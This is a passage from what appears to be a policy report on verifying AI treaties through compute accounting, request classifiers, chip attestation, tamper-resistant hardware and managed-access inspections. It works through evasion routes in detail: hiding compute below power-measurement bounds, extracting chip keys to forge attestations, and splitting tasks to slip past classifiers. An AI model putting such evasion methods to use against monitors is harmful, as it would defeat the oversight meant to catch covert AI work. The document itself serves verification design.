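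The last number is the problem because, as Baker and colleagues note, AI chips may run at anything from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of their peak speed, depending on the job and the software. At 20 percent, an H100 running the example model generates about 1,000 tokens a second, so 1,000 H100s generate about 86 billion a day. An operator that declares that amount but has software that reaches 40 percent could do the declared work with half its chips and use the rest in secret. But if the verifier assumes 40 percent, an honest operator that reaches only 20 will seem to be hiding the work of half its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that operators are efficient and giving them technical help to become so, though they acknowledge that this would mean transferring technology to a rival.

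Measuring power might seem to solve this, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured A100 chips and found that it varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format, and to a lesser extent with the numbers themselves. A cheat could do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the saved energy on something else:

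largest hidden computation = (energy saved on declared work + energy saved on overheads) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The machine also needs enough free time for the hidden work. Given both limits, they calculated that a power reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's full capacity in its declared number format. The figure exceeds 100 percent because the hidden work can use a faster format. This is a worst case, but in a real demonstration they hid 41 percent.

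A verifier who also re-ran the declared work could lower the worst case to 34 percent, and further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power would bring it to about 6 percent. Both figures depend on the verifier knowing the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet measure reliably from outside. If the 6 percent figure applied to 10,000 H100s, they could still do about 2 × 10²⁵ hidden operations in a year, or twenty times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run.

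The claim about quantity resembles a chemical material account, but its measure is much less reliable than a tonne of thiodiglycol, which weighs the same at every plant. To narrow the uncertainty, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware receipts for inference jobs too, which the verifier could add up and compare with the site's capacity. A network tap would also limit how much text could leave unseen, but would be of little use against a group of research agents that work inside the data centre for a month and send out one short file.

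### What the outputs are for

Baker and colleagues restrict their study to rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. "For medical use" is not such a property, so a verifier has to look for signs of purpose in the requests a model receives, the answers it gives and the tools it can use.

Reading the requests is the most direct method, and it can make a user's purpose fairly clear, as when someone pastes in a stolen password file and asks how to get further into the network. A classifier can do this at scale by labelling each request as, say, medicine, programming or military planning. This would quickly expose a supposed medical service that spent most of its time writing code for attacks. But because a classifier relies on the text it is given, it would usually miss an attacker who splits the job into innocent-looking questions.

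Few operators would let a foreign government read their users' requests, so an agreement is more likely to rely on summaries. Software could remove names, group similar requests, describe each group in a sentence, and discard any group small enough to identify somebody. The verifier might then learn that 40 percent of requests concerned medical scans and 15 percent concerned staff rotas. This would be good evidence of the service's main business, but discarding small groups would also remove a small military project. Both sides would also need to trust the software that wrote the summaries.

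Some requests give no indication of their purpose. "Which roads into the eastern district can carry a 20-tonne vehicle tonight?" might come from a hospital moving a scanner or an army moving artillery, and the correct answer is the same for both. Telling them apart requires knowing who asked and what they did next, which the data centre may have no record of. More detailed logs would not solve this problem, and the biological convention has the same difficulty with intent, since a better microscope would not show why a laboratory keeps anthrax.

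### A logistics model that could plan strikes

Suppose a defence ministry declares that a model with 100 billion weights, running on 500 chips, plans deliveries of food, fuel and spare parts to its bases. The model takes a list of vehicles, destinations, deadlines and blocked roads, and works out which vehicle should go where and when. Planning an air strike is a similar problem, with aircraft or missiles instead of vehicles, targets instead of destinations, and air defences instead of blocked roads. A model that is good at one would probably be useful for the other.

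A verifier with generous access might collect the following evidence.

| Finding | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run answers match the declared model | Declared purpose, weakly | The same weights can plan strikes |
| Plans match supplies that reached the bases | Declared purpose, weakly | An army needs supplies whatever else it does |
| The model has no link to weapons or targeting systems | Declared purpose, moderately | An officer can copy a plan by hand |
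| The inputs include the positions of enemy radars | Strikes, weakly | Transport aircraft need to avoid them |
| Some requests rank foreign buildings by the damage a hit would do | Strikes, strongly | The staff were preparing for a war game |
| The training program rewarded the model for destroying targets | Strikes, strongly | The developer adapted an older model |

Evidence against the declaration can be much stronger than evidence for it. Suppose the rival starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the model also plans strikes, or odds of 1 to 9. Confirming that the deliveries were real, however many there were, would hardly change these odds, because a ministry that planned strikes would still have to supply its soldiers. But suppose the verifier finds requests that rank foreign buildings by damage, and such requests are 50 times more likely if the model plans strikes than if it doesn't.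 That one discovery would raise the odds to 50 to 9, a probability of about 85 percent.

Accounting for the chips would not help either. Writing a thousand strike plans of 10,000 tokens each would take one chip less than three hours, which is under 0.001 percent of the site's monthly capacity. Randomly sampling requests would be more likely to work. If the site handled a million requests that month, a sample of 3,200 would probably include at least one of the strike plans. A reviewer would still have to recognise it as one. If the request called the targets "delivery points" and gave only their coordinates, the reviewer could easily check them against a map of the ministry's bases, but this would be harder if the army was already operating abroad.

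If the search found nothing, the rival could be fairly confident that the monitored service had seldom, if ever, planned strikes during that month. It still would not know whether a copy was running elsewhere or whether the ministry would use the model differently once a war began. It would also have to decide whether some of the declared work was acceptable, such as planning ammunition deliveries, which is logistics but may be necessary for an attack.

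### Copies, open models and weapons

All of these checks work only if the model runs where the verifier can monitor it. If the owner compressed the example model's weights to 4 bits each, a copy would take up only 50 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a single H100. A verifier could detect that compression from a page of the copy's output, but would first need to know that the copy existed. Baker and colleagues think secure chips might keep weights encrypted so that only other monitored chips could read them. The encryption would have to start before anyone had made an unprotected copy.

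Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody can make a claim about all its uses, and a developer can answer only for its own service. Publishing the weights does make it easier to check which model a service is running, because a verifier can regenerate the service's answers without needing anyone's secrets. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check several companies that sell access to an open Llama model.

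The use of AI in weapons is even harder to check. Harack and colleagues propose special monitoring hardware for data centres and a jointly checked facility for analysing the evidence, but they give rules on AI-enabled weapons a low rating because of technical limits and political sensitivity. They think the politics would remain difficult even with the verification methods best suited to weapons.

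Checking how a model is used would be hard in a drone that recognises vehicles. The drone may carry a small model on a cheap chip, so running it would not require a large cluster, and there is no network cable for a verifier to tap. Its makers could train the model on pictures of lorries and tanks that a border patrol might also use. An inspector who could read the software would learn which vehicles the drone fails to recognise and how to hide from it, and few armies would give a likely enemy that information. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could restrict the use of weapons data in large military models, but they concede that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks.

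Inspectors could count the drones, as they have long counted missiles. The owner could also demonstrate that a drone cannot fire without an officer's approval, but a software change could undo that afterwards, as with the Shenzhen pledge.

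## Whether a rival can trust the measuring hardware

Much of the evidence about training and use would be electronic, such as fingerprints of a chip's memory, hashes from a network tap or readings from a power probe. A government would rely on equipment that companies in the rival country may have designed, and that the rival may have had sole access to for months. It would need a way to tell genuine readings from forged ones.

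### How a chip vouches for itself

Chip makers already sell chips with attestation, a partial solution in which the chip signs a statement about itself. A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. Only the private key can produce a signature that matches the public key, and changing one character of the message invalidates the signature. A certificate is a signed message in which the signer confirms that a public key belongs to someone else.

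Nvidia has published little about how attestation works on its H100 chip, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced the process together from patents, talks and experiments:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip, where only a security processor can read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
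2. When the chip starts, permanent code loads the firmware (the chip's built-in software) and checks Nvidia's signature on it. The chip records hashes of its firmware and settings, which engineers call measurements. It also creates a second key for signing reports, and the burned-in key vouches for the second one.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip replies with a signed report that contains the measurements and the same number, so the owner cannot replay an old report.
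4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has cancelled any of them.
5. The verifier downloads the expected measurements from Nvidia and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that something holding an Nvidia-certified key reported approved firmware and settings after the verifier asked. If the key never left its chip, the report shows which firmware and settings that chip was running, but it doesn't cover the model or the training program. For those, the verifier needs a second report from the server's main processor, which measures the software the machine loaded at launch. Together, the two reports can show that a particular machine loaded particular code.

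Signed reports from a chip don't show who is using the machine. They also don't show where it is, which takes a separate check such as timed pings. If the measured code is a general program that accepts any model and any data, a hospital and a military hacking unit would produce identical reports. A thousand valid signatures show what a thousand chips loaded, but the owner may have another thousand that nobody has checked. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes attesting to properties of a model as well as to the code that runs it. That would help to confirm which model a site uses, but an owner who wants to attack networks is about as likely to have a signed coding model as one who wants to repair them.

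### What current chips offer

Nvidia introduced attestation on the H100 as part of confidential computing, a mode that encrypts data on its way to the chip and blocks outsiders from most of the chip's memory. Cloud customers use it to keep their work secret from the company that owns the data centre. When Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025, the mode did not yet support several H100s working together. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can also encrypt the traffic between chips in the same server.

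Confidential mode slows computing only a little if engineers set it up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight B200 chips and found that the mode slowed inference by about 1 to 3 percent and training by 10 to 13 percent. With poorly configured software, the slowdown was 30 to 40 percent. A 10 to 13 percent slowdown would add about two days to the 17-day run from the earlier example. But they did not measure traffic between servers, which any run of that size needs, and they assumed the mode was secure. They work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a commercial interest in confidential computing.

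Confidential mode can also work against a verifier. Nvidia built it to hide a customer's work from whoever runs the data center, so a tenant could use it to hide the training of a banned model from a cloud company. To prevent leaks, the mode also disables the tools engineers use to monitor a chip's activity in detail. A verifier would therefore want the attested software to include a program that logs every job. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because a developer can write code that disguises what it does. Asad and Grunseid found that energy use did not rise in confidential mode, so a power meter outside the chip should still be useful.

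Some companies want stronger evidence for commercial reasons. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to a specific set of weights. This would also protect the company against an employee who tampered with the model. IFP, a think tank that advocates hardware verification, accepts that today's AI technology provides no trustworthy way to do it.

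### Who holds the keys, and who holds the chips

Whoever controls Nvidia's root key decides which chips count as genuine. They could certify a key that belongs to no chip, and software with that key could then sign any report. They could also approve firmware that reports false measurements. A rival has to consider that a government might secretly order either.

The rival can't easily replace Nvidia's keys with its own. Nvidia uses separate security chips to attest to several components of its GB200 switch systems, and it does not support certificates for such chips from any other source. Intel offers its own attestation service, but the service forwards the evidence about Nvidia's chips to Nvidia and relies on Nvidia's response.

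How much this matters depends on who made the chips and who has them.

| Government doing the checking | Chips | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia chips in China | An American maker, and the chip's defences against a Chinese owner |
| United States | Huawei chips in China | A Chinese maker and a Chinese owner |
| China | Nvidia chips in the United States | An American maker and an American owner |

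Attestation is therefore most useful to Washington, for checking exported Nvidia chips. It offers Beijing very little assurance about American data centres, which have most of the world's AI computing capacity. Chinese officials might also suspect that the security features let Americans spy on a chip or switch it off. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards (Aarne and Petrie 2025, *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees). A rival might not find such a flaw in a chip even if it had the full design.

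Physical possession of the hardware is the other difficulty. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), researchers with physical access to a server read data that its processor should have kept secret. AMD plans no fix because it never promised that the product would withstand physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position on related work by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue. Nvidia's security model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, which Gu and colleagues report are considered highly impractical.

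These limits are reasonable for a bank that rents a server and mainly fears a hacker or a dishonest technician. But a treaty verifier has to assume that the hardware's owner is the attacker, and that it has a state laboratory, years to practise and thousands of chips it can destroy in the process.

An owner that extracted a chip's private key could make that chip appear to run approved software while it did something else. Two devices using the same key would look suspicious, so hiding a training run on declared chips would take about one key per chip. By the earlier figures, a year-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 80 keys, and one of 5 × 10²⁶ would need 40,000. Extracting 80 sounds feasible for a determined state that can extract one, but extracting 40,000 would be an industrial project and harder to keep secret. However, Aarne and Petrie point out that someone who just wants to get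 a powerful model out of the monitored system may need to break only one device.

### The December 2026 weaknesses

Attestation also relies on signatures that nobody can forge by mathematics alone. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

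The announcement does not mean that anyone can now forge an attestation. Nvidia's GB200 switch systems sign their measurements with ECDSA P-384, a widely used elliptic-curve method, and the companies have not disclosed whether it is affected. The announcement also gives no reason to doubt the hashes that developers would use to commit to their data and checkpoints. The companies say their findings do not affect the post-quantum signature standards, one of which relies entirely on hash functions.

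Much could depend on the signature method chosen for a chip at the factory. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports the NSA's advice that firmware signatures and the keys built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If a chip's signature method were broken, its owner could forge reports without opening the chip, and forging 40,000 reports might be little harder than forging one. The parties to a treaty that relied on those signatures would have to replace the chips or fall back on counting and inspection. The older methods are due to be replaced anyway. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) sets out the American plan, and *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030.

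For a rival, the secrecy may be worse than the weaknesses. Two American companies and the US government know which methods are weak, and the Chinese government may not. A Chinese verifier who receives a signed report from an American data centre now has a specific reason to wonder whether Americans can forge it. The US government could publish the details, but criminals could use them until everyone had changed their systems.

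Moving to the new standards will not settle the matter for good. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic published other research the same week that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the replacement signature standards. Anthropic described no practical break, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics long-term. According to the joint statement, the two sets of findings are unrelated. A cautious design would sign every report with two methods based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both, and would leave enough memory and processing power to replace either method later.

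### Building instruments that both sides could accept

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would place a small security processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the chip communicates with. An enclosure around the hardware would disable the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

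Aarne and Petrie describe several ways for rivals to agree on such a device. They could review an existing commercial design, which would be quickest, but chip companies rush products to market and usually design against attackers weaker than a state. They could also develop a new design together and make each side justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Open-source security projects such as OpenTitan might give them a starting point.

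If the blocs could not work together, each could build its own security processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each government would then need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure that protects the comparison. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that duplicating parts might raise the extra cost from 5 percent of the AI chip's price to 10 percent, which seems modest given that neither bloc would have to trust the other's engineers.

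The enclosure is probably the hardest part to agree on. Engineers can check much of a processor's logic and software mathematically, but they have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure will detect every intrusion. One bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open, but it could not also build the processors, because a hidden flaw might let it shut down its rival's data centres.

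A sound design is no use if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose putting observers from each bloc in the factories and having independent laboratories examine a random sample of finished devices. The chance of detection is calculated in the same way as for random checks of a training run. If the laboratories examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, assuming they could recognise the alteration. For 80 altered devices, enough for a year-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the chance would be only 8 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the laboratories would have to examine nearly 4 percent of all production.

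A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a visible mark if somebody opens it but does not disable the chip, so it works only if inspectors come back to look. An owner willing to be caught could break the seal and use the chips until the next visit. A skilled owner might replace the seal with a copy. For this reason, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* does not rely on seals or hardware signing keys as the only defence against tampering.

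The same design tries to avoid shared chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains that fast, complicated machines would re-run the declared work, but neither side would have to trust them for its security. Small, simple devices would do the sensitive jobs of hashing, comparing and limiting what information leaves, and each side would rely on devices it trusts. A device with one function and very little software has fewer places to hide a flaw than a modern AI chip with billions of transistors.

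Cankaya and colleagues take a similar approach to their network taps. They use passive splitters, which divide the light in a fibre-optic cable and contain no processor for anyone to subvert. When the device needs a random number, each side picks a number and publishes a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can choose the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

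Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem of mutual distrust. From 1996 to 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. A detector took the measurements behind a barrier, and the inspector saw only a light that meant yes or no. The host worried that the instrument would leak secrets, while the inspector worried that it would show "yes" whatever was in the container. One way to reassure the inspector is to make several identical instruments and let the inspector choose one at random to take home and dismantle. Britain and Norway later built a simple version of the instrument together. No arms control treaty has yet relied on such an instrument, even though its task is easier than an AI monitor's. It checks one fact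 about a stationary object, while a monitor on a chip cluster has to keep up with a huge and changing flow of data for years.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers so that an agreement would not depend on any single device: the chips' own security features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three layers each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5 percent. But the failures would be related if, for example, the chips, taps and meters all signed their reports with the same method, because somebody who could forge that signature would defeat all three. The two governments would get more from overlapping layers if different suppliers built them and they used different cryptography.

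| Approach | What a rival has to trust | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in current chips | The maker, its keys and the chip's physical defences | On sale, with 1 to 3 percent slower inference |
| FlexHEGs | The design, the factory and the enclosure | Under two years for one version, on a 2024 estimate |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | The seal, and inspectors' ability to spot a copy | Baker and colleagues still list secure server enclosures as a task |
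| Simple external devices | Its own device, and passive parts that both can inspect | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration |
| Overlapping layers | That the layers will not all fail together | Human sources are available now, but the technical layers need research |

### What adversarial tests have found so far

Most of these proposals have not been tested against a skilled attacker. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo's review of the field found significant progress on the algorithms but rated the security of recomputation servers, the installation of network taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". It also found that nobody had begun adversarial testing of recomputation.

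Lucid's own test site is meant to change this within 18 months. It will use two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads on them. A separate board will start before the rest of the server, check the server's firmware and sign its power readings. Another device will restrict network traffic. A computer inside the cluster will compare this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs and issue a receipt. The institute's security team will try to fake attestations and power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the equipment.

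Lucid has set targets for these tests but has not reported any results. One target is to estimate computation from power readings to within 10 percent. That would be progress, but at a site with 10,000 chips, a 10 percent error could hide the work of 1,000 chips, and 800 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. The institute's attackers will probably have less time and money than a state that wanted to cheat.

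A published failure would still be useful, because two governments are more likely to accept an instrument if both have been able to study its faults. Scher and Thiergart argue that, until the technology is ready, physical access can often substitute for it. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count its chips and leave cameras behind have less need to trust data from the chips themselves.

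## Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

Inspectors inside a data centre can rely less on its electronics, but they will also see things unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear negotiators had the same difficulty in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have helped, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

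### Enough access, but not too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has blocked most attempts at arms control. Their argument has five steps:

1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to limit it.
2. Each will keep to a limit only if the other would probably detect a breach in time to respond.
3. A state can always make its breaches detectable by opening its territory widely enough.
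4. The same access also exposes other secrets, such as a base's weak points, which the rival could exploit in a war or an arms race.
5. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of access is high enough to reassure the monitor and low enough to be safe for the host.

Their model gives the minimum level of monitoring. Leaving out the discount they apply to later payoffs, monitoring deters cheating if:

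[*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the deal that a cheater would lose, *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. With made-up values of 5 percent for *λ*, 40 for *S*, 200 for *G* and 2 for *k*, monitors need a 16 percent chance of detection per period. This is stricter than it sounds, because the chance of detection over ten periods is then about 82 percent.

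The most inspection a host will accept depends on what else the monitor would learn. The host would refuse inspections if they revealed so much that the monitor would do better by attacking or out-arming it than by keeping the deal. The gap between this maximum and the minimum inspectors need closes when a weapon is small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to see more. It also closes when the host keeps other secrets at the same sites.

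The secret a state wants to keep from inspectors may be a weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how few military supplies the country had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard".

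Both this theory and the related one in *Dual Use Deception* fit the biological protocol, because inspectors could not have detected violations without seeing too much. This theory fits the chemical treaty better, because it depends on how damaging the exposed secrets are, not on how much civilian industry is involved, and most of the chemical secrets were less valuable than the biological ones.

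But the theory does not explain why governments disagreed about the same biological protocol, or why Mahley went from confidence about protecting secrets to alarm within ten months, when the technology had hardly changed.

Governments' decisions depend on how severe they believe the trade-off to be, and Coe and Vaynman show that this belief can change quickly. In the 1980s, American officials proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. Later they proposed to monitor a single factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but would reveal no details of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at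 home can lead rivals who expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification. That would help to explain why states agreed on the chemical treaty just after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Managed access

Negotiators can ease the trade-off by agreeing in advance on what a host may hide. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* does this for challenge inspections, which one state requests because it suspects another. The inspectors and the host negotiate which places the team may enter and what it may do there. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the host may:

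- remove sensitive papers and log off its computers;
- put shrouds over displays, stores and equipment;
- restrict sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals, or what they break down into, are present;
- offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the host must allow as much access as its constitution permits, and it may not use these rights to hide a breach. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way, such as by lifting part of a shroud or letting someone look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors may not record information that is clearly irrelevant.

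Random selective access works like the random checks of a training run. Suppose a site has 40 buildings and the inspectors may choose ten to enter, while the other 30 stay closed. If one building holds a weapons line, the inspectors have a 25 percent chance of entering it, and if four do, they have about a 70 percent chance of entering at least one.

An inspector learns little from a shroud alone, since a host would cover a secret radar as readily as a reactor for nerve agent. If the host lifts a corner and the inspector sees electronics and no pipework, the inspector can rule out the reactor without learning how the radar works. The host's duty to offer such alternatives is therefore what makes managed access useful to a verifier. It is also the easiest part to abuse, because the annex does not define a reasonable effort and gives the host up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country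 to let it into the site. Acts Online's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* reproduces the clause that applies the same managed access rules to routine inspections of ordinary chemical plants.

### Visits to biological plants

American drug companies doubted that managed access would protect them enough. In a joint paper on the proposed protocol, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and PhRMA, the US drug industry's association, agreed that managed access should apply to everything inspectors did on site. Both supported challenge investigations, but they disagreed about visits that implied no accusation. FAS thought these visits were essential, while the industry thought they were not worth the risk to its trade secrets and its plants' reputations.

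The governments' own rehearsals had suggested otherwise. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) also quotes a paper from the VEREX study noting that officials in almost every country already visited biological plants under manufacturing and safety rules. But a company has less to fear from its own government's inspectors than from a rival government's. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later asked more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections in detail. It hoped drug companies would help negotiators as much as chemical companies had.

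Rivals visited each other's biological sites in the early 1990s. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed research at an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a secret Soviet weapons programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, ran part of it. Under pressure from Washington and London, President Gorbachev invited American and British experts to see some of Biopreparat's institutes. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes what followed. Kelly, a British government adviser, took part in all the visits, so he knew them well but was not neutral.

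The two sides negotiated the terms for so long that the Soviet authorities had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The visitors went to four institutes in January 1991. Officials at Obolensk kept them out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts claimed that milling machines were for grinding salt.

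Gorbachev's invitation had been unconditional, but his government soon demanded return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. It saw derelict equipment from the weapons programme the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed that the country had kept its capability in reserve.

The three governments formalised the visits in September 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia agreed to open any non-military biological site at any time, subject to protection for trade secrets, and an agreement in 1993 introduced managed access. American and British teams then visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994. Russia defined some of the sites by legal ownership, so the teams could not fully explore neighbouring buildings that belonged to other organisations. Three of the visits still revealed signs of weapons work since 1975, such as hardened production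 halls and space for weapons-filling lines.

In February 1994 Russian inspectors came to two Pfizer sites in the United States at 48 hours' notice. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed the company's commercial interests. A month later Evans Medical in Liverpool, helped by government advisers, handled the Russians' requests comfortably and showed that its plant had never done banned work. These visits suggest that a well-prepared company can protect its secrets even from a rival, but two companies are a small sample, and Pfizer evidently disagreed. Pfizer's reaction alarmed the rest of the American drug industry and, according to Kelly, contributed to the US rejection of the protocol in 2001.

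The process broke down mainly over military sites, which Russia refused to open. The Americans and British thought the core of the programme was military and Biopreparat was peripheral. New rules in 1994 limited each visit to two days and required all sides to agree on its objectives. That October, Russia gave an account of its past programme that fell well short of what the other two governments expected. The governments also disagreed about sites in other countries. The last communication was a letter from Russia's foreign minister in April 1996, which the US government never answered.

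Kelly also blames reciprocity. The Americans and British were investigating a particular suspect, and return visits let Russia make accusations of its own. But he concedes that reciprocity kept the process going, and that Russia might have stopped the visits earlier without it.

Refusing access is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. Kelly compared Russia with Iraq because both had denied everything until a defector talked, and then made only a partial admission. He still thought it "remotely possible" that both had really ended their programmes. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had no such weapons left and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though the government planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The inspections Iraq obstructed were mostly of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both concealed weapons work and guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection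 teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. A state with no banned weapons may therefore refuse access to the same buildings as a state that has them.

Some members of the Biological Weapons Convention have since tried voluntary peer reviews, which France proposed in 2011. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) describes how a government invites others to assess selected parts of its compliance, sometimes with visits to facilities. The host can protect its secrets because it decides what to show, but a suspicious rival learns little as a result.

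### The secrets in a data centre

A chemical inspector can often avoid seeing a company's secrets by staying out of certain rooms. This kind of separation is harder in a data centre, where the same chips might process a bank's data in the morning and an intelligence agency's in the afternoon, so a full record of what the chips did would expose both.

| Secret | Check that could expose it | Possible protection |
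|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Re-running answers or training steps | A sealed site that releases only the result |
| Training methods | Reading the developer's code | Software that tests the code without showing it to anyone |
| Customers' data | Classifying the requests a model receives | Summaries that leave out small groups |
| Military work | A log of every job | Separate buildings, or totals only |

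Weights are the most valuable of these secrets, but no inspector could memorise 100 billion numbers. An inspector could more easily remember a training method that saves a rival months of work, because it might fit on one page of code.

Harack and colleagues designed their proposals for the hard case of a treaty that covers even secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Governments could instead exempt military clusters altogether. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, and Coe and Vaynman defend this limit because Iran might have found broader monitoring too dangerous to accept. An exemption would be riskier for AI, since a military cluster could carry out training runs that the agreement banned elsewhere.

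### A building that answers yes or no

To check AI work without revealing it, Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, possibly on neutral ground, that could run calculations on secret material. A check of a training record might go as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the building, its machines and the checking program, and agree on a question, such as whether the declared code and data produced a particular model.
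2. The developer sends in its records in encrypted form, and the machines compare them with the hashes it published earlier.
3. The machines re-run a random sample of the training.
4. The answer, yes or no, leaves the building, and the machines erase everything else.

The data centre would act as a neutral third party. Coe and Vaynman accept that a third party with full access could in principle remove the trade-off if it reported only whether a state was complying. But one side may suspect the third party of bias, and the other may fear that spies have infiltrated it, as US spies reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. These concerns could also apply to the data centre, because the people who design and maintain its machines have loyalties. If the building held both countries' best models, it would be a more attractive target than any single lab.

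The forum post *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* suggests a way to control what leaves such a building, though the idea is at an early stage. Signals would pass through glass as pulses of light, so that neither side's electronics touched the other's, and splitters would give each side a copy of everything that entered or left. This would make it hard to send out a stolen file unnoticed, but the two sides would still have to make sure that a permitted answer did not contain a hidden message.

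Elsewhere, inspectors could work with hashes instead of data, as they would with network taps. A hash protects data only if nobody can guess what the data are. If a developer published the hash of a well-known dataset, a rival could hash every dataset it knew and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the data before hashing. But hashing does not hide the amount or timing of network traffic, which might show how many chips are working on a job and how often they fail.

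The parties can also agree to ask only narrow questions. The sensor proposed for the Soviet missile factory was one example. According to Dando's *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, every member would receive the biological protocol's declaration forms, so the drafters tried to keep trade secrets out of them and used yes-or-no questions where possible.

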